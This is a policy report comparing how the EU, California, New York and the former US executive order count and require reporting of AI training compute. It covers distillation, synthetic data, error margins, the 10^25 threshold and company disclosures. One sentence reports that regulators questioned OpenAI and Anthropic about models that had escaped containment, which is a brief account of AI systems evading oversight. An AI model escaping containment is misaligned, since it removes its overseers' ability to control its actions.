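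Developers should count the forward passes that generated any synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including the passes for text they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

The annex also lists work that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
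- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating data
- training the parent models used in distillation, which are the teachers
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models
- recomputation to save memory

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That makes sense for text a developer finds on the web. But under the annex's wording, a developer could also publish its own synthetic dataset and leave the compute used to generate it out of its total.

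The rules also treat rejected data unevenly. A developer that generates 6 trillion tokens and finds all of them useless can treat the work as a failed experiment and count none of the compute, but if it keeps 1 percent of the tokens, it has to count the compute used to generate all 6 trillion.

The Commission draws a clearer line on research than the Forum, which excludes discarded branches because their information is not "explicitly" in the final model. Under the Commission's wording, a crashed run doesn't qualify for the exclusion if its successful rollouts later become training data, because it contributed more than lessons. The annex is unclear on whether trials count when software runs thousands of them and picks the training settings by itself, because the exclusion is worded for results that people read and learn from.

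The exclusions for teachers and reward models cover only the compute used to train them. The general rule presumably includes the forward passes in which a teacher scores the student's text or a reward model grades rollouts, because these contribute to the student's capabilities. It presumably also includes generating the rollouts, which the annex never mentions. Some academic researchers count this way. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small language models, adds up the compute for the student's training, the teacher's scoring passes and any text the models generate during training, but leaves out the teacher's training.

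The exclusion for teacher models applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so it covers a model that learns from its own output. Read literally, this would let a developer leave out the model's own pretraining. The Commission can't have meant that, since it also wants developers to count all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

### Merged models

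Developers sometimes build a model from the parameters of existing ones, by averaging them or using them as a starting point. The Commission would add the compute used to train those parameters to the new model's total. If a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even if another company did the original training.

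The annex doesn't specify how to count compute when the merged models share an ancestor. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 10^24 each, and averages them. Counting the base once gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting it for each version gives 1.4 × 10^25. The first figure is the sensible one because the developer trained the base only once.

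### The 30 percent margin

The Commission lets developers use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. It allows this margin because developers have to make some estimates before training ends. It also expects them to document their assumptions, method and remaining uncertainty, none of which the Forum asks for.

A report of 10^25 FLOP could therefore mean a true total anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be above or below the 10^25 threshold.

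The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), set a much tighter margin. It accepted approximations that change the result by less than 5 percent, the same limit as the Forum's. It already included synthetic data, and let developers use reasonable estimates when another company's model had generated the text, since a buyer may not know how much text the seller discarded. It excluded research before the main pretraining run, but its counting rules did not mention teacher models, reward models or recomputation, which the Commission excluded only in the final version.

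### A narrower rule from outside experts

Erben and colleagues offer the most detailed academic alternative. They were among the outside experts who advised the Commission while it drafted the guidelines. They started from the Forum's brief and tried to extend it to newer techniques. Their study does not represent the Commission's position, and the Commission took the opposite approach to synthetic data.

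They would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state. This excludes work whose product another developer could reuse, such as generating a set of synthetic textbooks, which would be just as useful for training a different model. Generating rollouts would count because they show what one particular model gets right and wrong at one point in its training.

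The second half of the test can greatly change the compute count. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned by playing against itself and searching through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and that training on that move used about 10^11. Counting only the training step would omit more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the version of the program that generated them.

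For language models, the amounts have often been tiny. Erben and colleagues also examined Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI adapted from Llama 3.1. In one stage, AllenAI trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Other models wrote and graded many of those answers, and the study excludes the compute they used because anyone could reuse the results. It does count the compute used by a frozen copy of the model to calculate how likely each answer was, since those numbers are useless for any other model. The training and these calculations took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model, yet the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

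Erben and colleagues would not require developers to count in detail any work that adds up to less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. They would also have developers estimate compute from both the architecture and the hardware, then average the two estimates. Across 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts either method, although the typical difference between them is larger than its 30 percent margin.

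The study's main text recommends averaging the two estimates with the geometric mean, but the model guidance in its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the two estimates differ. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

### Do the exclusions create loopholes?

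The main objection to narrow counting rules is that a developer can move work out of the count without weakening the model. This is in line with Epoch AI's criticism of what such rules omit. Erben and colleagues concede that any definition gives developers a reason to choose techniques that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

Some exclusions don't have this problem. A developer gains nothing by doing more recomputation. Discarded branches are a poor way to hide compute, because a developer can exclude a branch only if it abandons the resulting parameters, and it then still has to train the real model.

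Leaving out the compute used to train teacher models is a much more serious gap. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and never releases it. If the company copies the model's parameters into a new model and trains it with another 10^24 FLOP, the Commission would count 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company instead trains a new, smaller model on the large model's output, the Commission would count the compute used to generate that output and train the smaller model, but none of the original 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both new models benefit from the same large training run, but the second could easily stay below the threshold.

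DeepSeek-V3.2, which learned from the output of specialist models, comes close to this. Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to generate that output would count if the data is private, but the compute used to train the specialists through reinforcement learning probably would not. DeepSeek may have had good technical reasons for this design, and nothing suggests that it was trying to lower a reported figure, but the loophole can distort the figures anyway.

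The case for narrow counting is that a threshold is meant to indicate what a model can do, which depends only on the operations that shaped the model. Counting all research compute would mostly measure how the company works. Based on Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI, it could also increase the totals for released models up to about tenfold.

Adding the teacher's full training compute to the student's has a similar flaw. DistilBERT nearly matched its teacher with 3 percent of the training compute, so its own total greatly understates its capability. But adding the teacher's compute would bring DistilBERT to at least 103 percent of the teacher's total and wrongly rank it above the model it imitated.

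Teachers also serve more than one purpose. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of how to divide compute between teacher and student, accounts for this by counting an adjustable fraction of the compute used to train the teacher and another of the compute used to run it. Both fractions are zero if the teacher's compute is already accounted for elsewhere. Both are one if the developer trains a teacher for a single student, which the study calls the worst case. Training a teacher with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could thus add anywhere from zero to 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a student's total. If five students shared that compute equally, each would be assigned 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but a developer would not know the right share until it had decided how many students to train.

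Erben and colleagues see no reliable way around this. They argue that even if a developer could measure how much an auxiliary model improved the final one, nobody knows how to convert that improvement into a number of operations. A regulator also can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic data, they add, let alone which model wrote it. They also don't want the rules to favour companies that buy synthetic data over companies that generate their own.

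These are good reasons not to add a teacher's full compute to the student's total, but they don't justify keeping the teacher secret. A developer could report the student's total by a narrow rule and separately list any teacher above a certain size, with its own training compute. The regulator would then know about the teacher, and nobody would have to decide how to divide its compute among its students. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its compute is below the threshold, but it needs to know of a reason to examine that model.

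Counting rules could also exempt training done only to reduce risks to society. Without this exemption, a developer just below a threshold might skip some safety training to stay below it. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training often improves capabilities too, and the two effects are hard to separate. A developer with a total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP would need to label only 5 × 10^23 of it as safety work to fall below 10^25. The Commission removes part of the disincentive to do safety work by excluding evaluations and red-teaming, so testing a model more thoroughly never raises its total.

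### The rules side by side

| Work | Forum | Commission (cumulative total) | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating rollouts | Not addressed | Not named, but within the general rule | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Not addressed | Counted if private, including rejected text | Not counted if reusable |
| Training a teacher | Not addressed | Not counted | Not counted if the teacher is frozen |
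| Running a teacher to score the student's text | Not addressed | Not named, but within the general rule | Counted |
| Discarded branches | Not counted | Not counted if they yield only lessons for people | Not counted |
| Models built from existing ones | Counted together if the parts train jointly | Compute for the reused parameters added | Added for averaged models; largest part only for a mixture of experts |
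| Recomputation | Not counted | Not counted | Left out by the formula |
| Room for error | Approximations under 5% | 30% of the reported figure | No detailed count for work under 20% |

The rules for models built from existing ones differ more than their row in the table suggests. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission would count at least 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute used to train the largest component, plus any further training. They reason that such a model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute, and would reconsider it if that happened.

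### One model, four totals

Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, with full recomputation. Some of the text comes from an unreleased teacher model of the same size, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The teacher generated 6 trillion tokens, some of which the developer rejected, and the developer keeps the dataset private. The developer then generates a trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on all of them. It also abandons one branch.

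The table gives each item in units of 10^24 FLOP. The last column counts every operation, which none of the three rules would do.

| Work | Forum | Erben and colleagues | Commission | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Training on rollouts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Generating rollouts | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating synthetic data | – | – | 1.2 | 1.2 |
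| Discarded branch | – | – | – | 3.0 |
| Recomputation | – | – | – | 2.8 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | – | 20.0 |
| **Total** | **9.0** | **9.2** | **10.4** | **36.2** |

Some of these entries depend on how one reads the rules. The Forum's column is based on the assumption that a developer leaves out whatever the brief doesn't mention. A developer that included both kinds of generation would get 1.04 × 10^25, the same as under the Commission's rule. The Commission's column is based on the assumptions that generating rollouts falls under the general rule, that the developer learned something from the discarded branch but kept no part of it in the model, and that training on the teacher's text counts as distillation. If the Commission didn't regard the teacher as a parent model, the general rule could include the teacher's training compute, and the total would be 3.04 × 10^25.

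Only the Commission's rule and the full count put this model above 10^25. It crosses that threshold under the Commission's rule only because the rule counts the compute used to generate the synthetic data. If the developer published the dataset, the total under that rule would drop to 9.2 × 10^24, below the threshold, even though the model would be the same.

The Commission's error margin is wider than the gap between its total and the Forum's. The gap is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, while 30 percent of the Forum's total is 2.7 × 10^24. A developer that reported 9.0 × 10^24 would be within the permitted error of the Commission's total, even if it had left out all the synthetic data. The margin is meant to cover uncertain estimates, so knowingly leaving out work that the rule includes would still be a breach. But a regulator could not detect that from the total alone and would need the documentation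 behind the estimate, with a separate figure for each kind of work.

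## What the law requires developers to report

The EU AI Act requires developers to give a regulator a figure for training compute. California and New York instead use compute to decide which companies must follow their safety rules. A US federal reporting duty ended in January 2025. None of these laws requires developers to publish the figure.

### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and further duties for those with systemic risk. It gives no compute figure for identifying general-purpose models, so the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video.

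This criterion is only indicative. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that only transcribes speech. The model meets the criterion but isn't general-purpose, because it performs one narrow task. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the AI Office first proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some small research models from universities and non-profits were not typical of what the Act should cover. Even so, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that by July 2025 Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might be.

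The EU AI Act sets the threshold for systemic risk in *Article 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

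### Notifying the Commission

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or the developer learns that it will. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in the Commission's *Article 52* keeps this deadline.

The deadline will often fall before training begins, because the Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run. A developer that finishes planning a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March should notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training starts in April. The Commission could therefore know about a model months before the public does.

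If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep monitoring the total, even after release. The Commission treats all of a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later plans another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total will be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this.

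The notification should give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the developer estimated it. The second digit suggests more precision than the Commission's 30 percent margin of error supports. The guidelines don't require separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, although a good description of the method might reveal some of them.

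A developer can argue in its notification that its model does not pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot base its argument on safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk rather than as evidence that there is none.

A developer that wants an exemption can probably best argue that its model is well behind the leading ones. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise. The Commission will consider benchmark results and how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used about a fortieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so its developer might have a good case. However, the Commission strongly advises developers to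 include the model's architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples, so they may have to reveal much more than their compute.

### Technical documentation

Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, even for models trained with well below 10^25 FLOP. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include the computational resources used for training. The annex gives the number of floating-point operations only as an example, so its wording might also allow a figure in chip hours.

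The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a standard form for this documentation, with entries for the amount of computation and the method used to calculate it. According to the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, developers submit this information only when the AI Office requests it and states its legal basis and purpose. National authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office.

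Companies that build products on a model must receive some of the documentation without having to ask for it. Annex XII lists what they must receive, and the list does not include training compute. They may still need the compute figure if they modify the model.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, which doesn't contain the form, and Meta didn't sign the code at all. Both companies still have to meet the Act's own documentation requirements.

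Some developers of open models are exempt from the documentation duty. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and share the model without payment, and publish its parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. A licence that limits the model to research or requires large companies to seek extra permission doesn't qualify. The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so an open model above 10^25 FLOP needs full documentation.

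### Confidentiality and fines

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's guide to the Act's timetable, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the same protection. The public could infer from the list that a model had probably passed 10^25 FLOP, but the Act does not require the list to include the amount of compute used.

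A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators have to show that information is "strictly necessary", a term the Act leaves undefined, while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming confidentiality. This objection is weaker for compute than for most other information, because the Act and the guidelines name compute explicitly. A company would find it hard to argue that the Commission doesn't need the number that determines whether the 10^25 threshold applies. It could more plausibly resist requests for the logs or design details needed to check that number.

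The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3 percent limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's rules, intentionally or through negligence, and giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A developer could therefore be fined for failing to notify or for supplying a false figure.

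The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the power to fine those developers began on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). According to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety and security, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of their training data. In November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. None of these requests, as described, concerns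 compute, but the Commission can use the same power to demand a developer's documentation, including its compute figure.

### Companies that modify another developer's model

Many companies start with someone else's model and train it further. The Commission considers such a company the provider of a new general-purpose model, with its own duties, if the added training used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

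Both amounts grow with the model's size, so a company reaches the limit by training on roughly a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 5 trillion tokens. A company below the limit has none of these duties. A company above it has to document only its own changes, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the law presumes the modified model does too, and the company has to notify the Commission.

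If the modifier can't reasonably find out or estimate how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. The table shows how much difference this can make.

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | One third | Fallback if the figure were unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
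| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Grok 3 (outside estimate) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

For a model on the scale of Grok 3, the fallback is about 46 times lower than the normal limit. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make its customers responsible for modifications that would otherwise fall below the normal limit. Customers can avoid this by estimating the compute themselves, but that is difficult if they know neither the model's size nor its training data.

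The Commission says few modifications may currently meet the criterion, but Cursor's added training for Composer 2.5 was about 17 times the one-third threshold.

The rule can also leave a model above 10^25 FLOP with no one required to report it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25, but the second company has added slightly less than a third of the original compute, so it normally isn't a provider and has no duty to notify. The first company's own model is below the threshold. The Commission could intervene, since the one-third rule is only indicative, but it would first have to find out about the model.

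### The rescinded US reporting rules

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created the first US reporting duty based on training compute. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government require information from industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

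Companies had to tell the federal government about their current and planned training, how they protected it, who held the model's parameters and how the model performed in safety tests. The order didn't list total training compute as a separate item, although reporting a model showed that it was above the threshold. The order also gave no rule for counting the compute used for rollouts, synthetic data or teacher models.

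The order did require owners of computing clusters to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second and had a fast enough network. It didn't specify which number format to use for that speed. About 101,000 H100s would reach it at their 16-bit peak, but only about 51,000 would be needed at their 8-bit peak.

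In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report each quarter any covered training they were doing or planned to start within six months. Companies would then have had to answer the bureau's follow-up questions. The reports would have been confidential. The bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

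No federal statute had replaced the order by the end of 2025. That December, Trump instructed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which put the remaining US rules at some risk.

Two sets of voluntary commitments made in 2024 also did not include a duty to publish training compute. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May, companies promised to publish how they would assess and manage severe risks. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to major new models before and after release.

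### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The law applies once a developer starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold.

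The definition covers post-training more clearly than the federal order's does. It also seems to cover a company that builds on someone else's model, since it refers to changes a developer makes to a "preceding foundation model". It doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, and it provides no margin of error or estimation method.

When developers release a new frontier model, they have to publish a report with information such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They send California's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. None of these documents has to include a compute figure. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation.

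New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 added the condition that the compute for the final training run cost more than $100 million at average US cloud prices. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million. At that price, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to meet both conditions, and more as prices fell.

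That version also covered a smaller model distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. At the same price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the main threshold. The clause was an unusually direct way to address models that use little compute of their own because they learn from a more powerful model, and it required no decision about how to divide the powerful model's compute.

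Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The changes included a $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and a start date of 1 January 2027. The act covers safety plans and incident reports. Like SB 53, it does not require developers to report or publish their training compute.

| Regime | Trigger (operations) | Compute information due | Recipient and timing | Publication required? |
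|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | About 10^23 | Resources used for training | AI Office or national authorities, on request | No |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | Total FLOP and method | Commission, within two weeks | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Training activities; total power of large clusters | Federal government, on an ongoing basis | No |
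| California SB 53 | 10^26 | None | – | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 | None | – | No |

### The dispute over 10^25

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American ones, and Epoch AI had counted 33 models above it by about mid-2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more were likely to pass it in the following months.

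Forecasts for later years are higher. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. According to UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel expects hundreds in the next few years and doubts that anyone knows how the AI Office will supervise them. Soares reports that the office has 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

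The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole Act by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported pairing a revision with a way for developers to rebut the classification. Article 52 already allows individual rebuttals, but the developer must argue each one and the Commission must review it.

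The Commission planned to brief member states on the subject in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, based on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. By April, the Commission had not committed to a change. The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, when Martens called for a review.

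How the Commission should update the threshold depends on what it is meant to identify. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it needs to rise as their training compute grows. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, then at the current growth rate the new threshold would be as far behind the frontier after about 17 months as 10^25 was at the time of the change. If the threshold is meant to identify models that can do a certain amount of harm, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Article 51 lists both better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update, without specifying whether the threshold should rise or fall.

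A relative threshold would avoid repeated revisions. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A small office could manage that number. But a developer's duties would depend on its competitors' compute, which is often secret, and a dangerous model could stop being covered just because someone trained a much larger one.

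Changing the threshold would also affect companies that modify models. The fallback for models with systemic risk is a third of the threshold, so raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would raise the fallback to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Should compute trigger legal duties?

The EU's rule goes further than the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. Once a model passes 10^25 FLOP, the developer has all the duties for systemic risk unless the Commission accepts its argument for an exemption. A rule that only required notification would be closer to what Heim and Koessler propose.

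In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. She adds that governments had given little justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 in particular. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that performed worse than Llama 3 8B, which was released the following year with less than a twentieth as many parameters.

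Falcon 180B and Llama 3 8B differ less in compute than in size, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text. Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP (180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens), roughly five times as much as Llama 3 8B. A compute threshold would therefore rank the two models less badly than a parameter threshold would, but still in the wrong order.

Hooker's criticism is most convincing against a threshold that stays fixed for years. Flagging some harmless models is acceptable, since a developer or regulator can test them and rule them out. Dangerous models below the threshold are a bigger problem, because they might go untested. Hooker suggests thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. An index might catch more dangerous models, but it would be harder to calculate before training and easier to dispute.

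Developers might also stay below a threshold by choosing different techniques. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, 2025) examines four such techniques, and existing rules address some better than others.

| Technique | How it can keep the total low | Legal response |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A little extra training can improve a model a lot | The EU and California count it, but it may add too little to matter |
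| Reusing models | A new model learns from an existing one, for example through distillation | New York's 2025 bill covered some distilled models; the EU leaves out the teacher's training |
| Expanding models | The developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | The EU counts the compute behind the reused parameters |
| More compute per answer | The model reasons for longer or makes more attempts | No threshold for training compute can count this |

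The first three are partly problems of definition, and legislators can reduce them by improving the counting rules. The fourth is different because the extra compute comes after training and can vary between users. A similar difficulty arises if, as Epoch AI argues, some kinds of training compute improve a model far more than others. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold is a better answer to both problems, provided the Commission has another way to learn about those models.

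Removing the compute threshold would also cause problems. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. Without the threshold, developers would have to judge for themselves whether their models' capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, often before they had a finished model to test.

Compute thresholds are therefore easier to justify for reporting than for safety duties. Reporting a figure that the developer already has takes little work, so a low threshold does little harm if it covers some unremarkable models. Extensive testing and security take much more work, and there is a better case for basing those duties on what the model can do.

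## What developers publish and why they disagree

No law requires developers to publish their training compute, so each company decides what to disclose. Most of the leading ones give no total. But within two weeks in late 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all released training figures of a kind that developers usually keep private.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A group of university researchers has scored AI companies on openness since 2023. The third edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 indicators, most of which measure whether a company discloses a particular fact about its flagship model. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, seven of which submitted reports on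 their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered public information, using an AI agent to help them search.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, not far above the 37 of the first edition. Part of the fall comes from changes to the test. The researchers replaced the old indicators, made several of them stricter, and scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14), and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years also went down, including Meta, which lost 29 points, and Mistral, which lost 37.

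Nine of the Index's indicators concern compute. One covers the amount used in the final training run, and another covers the amount used to develop the model, including experiments. Companies often fail to distinguish these two totals. The rest cover how long development took, the type and number of chips, who provided them, the energy and water used, the carbon emitted, and how the company divides compute among its teams.

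Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored highest overall, with 95 points, so it must have met at least four of the nine compute indicators. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that its model took 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP to train, along with its energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three but still had the third-highest score, so even a fairly open company may stop publishing its training compute. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size. Without a model's size, outsiders can't count its training operations from the architecture.

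All five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. The researchers don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the most opaque topics.

Asking companies directly helped for a while. In 2024, several published operation counts and hardware details for the first time, in reports they wrote for the Index. A year later, 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 percent, according to Stanford CRFM.

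### From an exact total to nothing

Companies that disclose something about compute do it in very different forms.

| Form | Example | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total | Meta: 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B | The total, and whether it fits the published size and data |
| Chip hours | DeepSeek: 2.664 million hours to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 | The total, given a guess at utilisation |
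| Statement about a threshold | Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not a 10^26 FLOP model | An upper limit |
| Relative amount | xAI: ten times as much reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3 | A ratio between two unknown amounts |
| Refusal | OpenAI: no figure for GPT-4 | Nothing |

Meta and DeepSeek also published their models' parameters, so they had less left to keep secret. Anthropic's statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the public through Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. The statement showed that the model fell below the American thresholds, but not whether it exceeded the European one.

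xAI has presented the growth of its Grok models in charts of relative compute. These show the company's own direction, but a reader can't compare a ratio with another company's total unless one of the two amounts is known. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, withheld the architecture, hardware and training compute because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The same two reasons still come up in most arguments about disclosure.

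### Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). The models below that level include some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude takes, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

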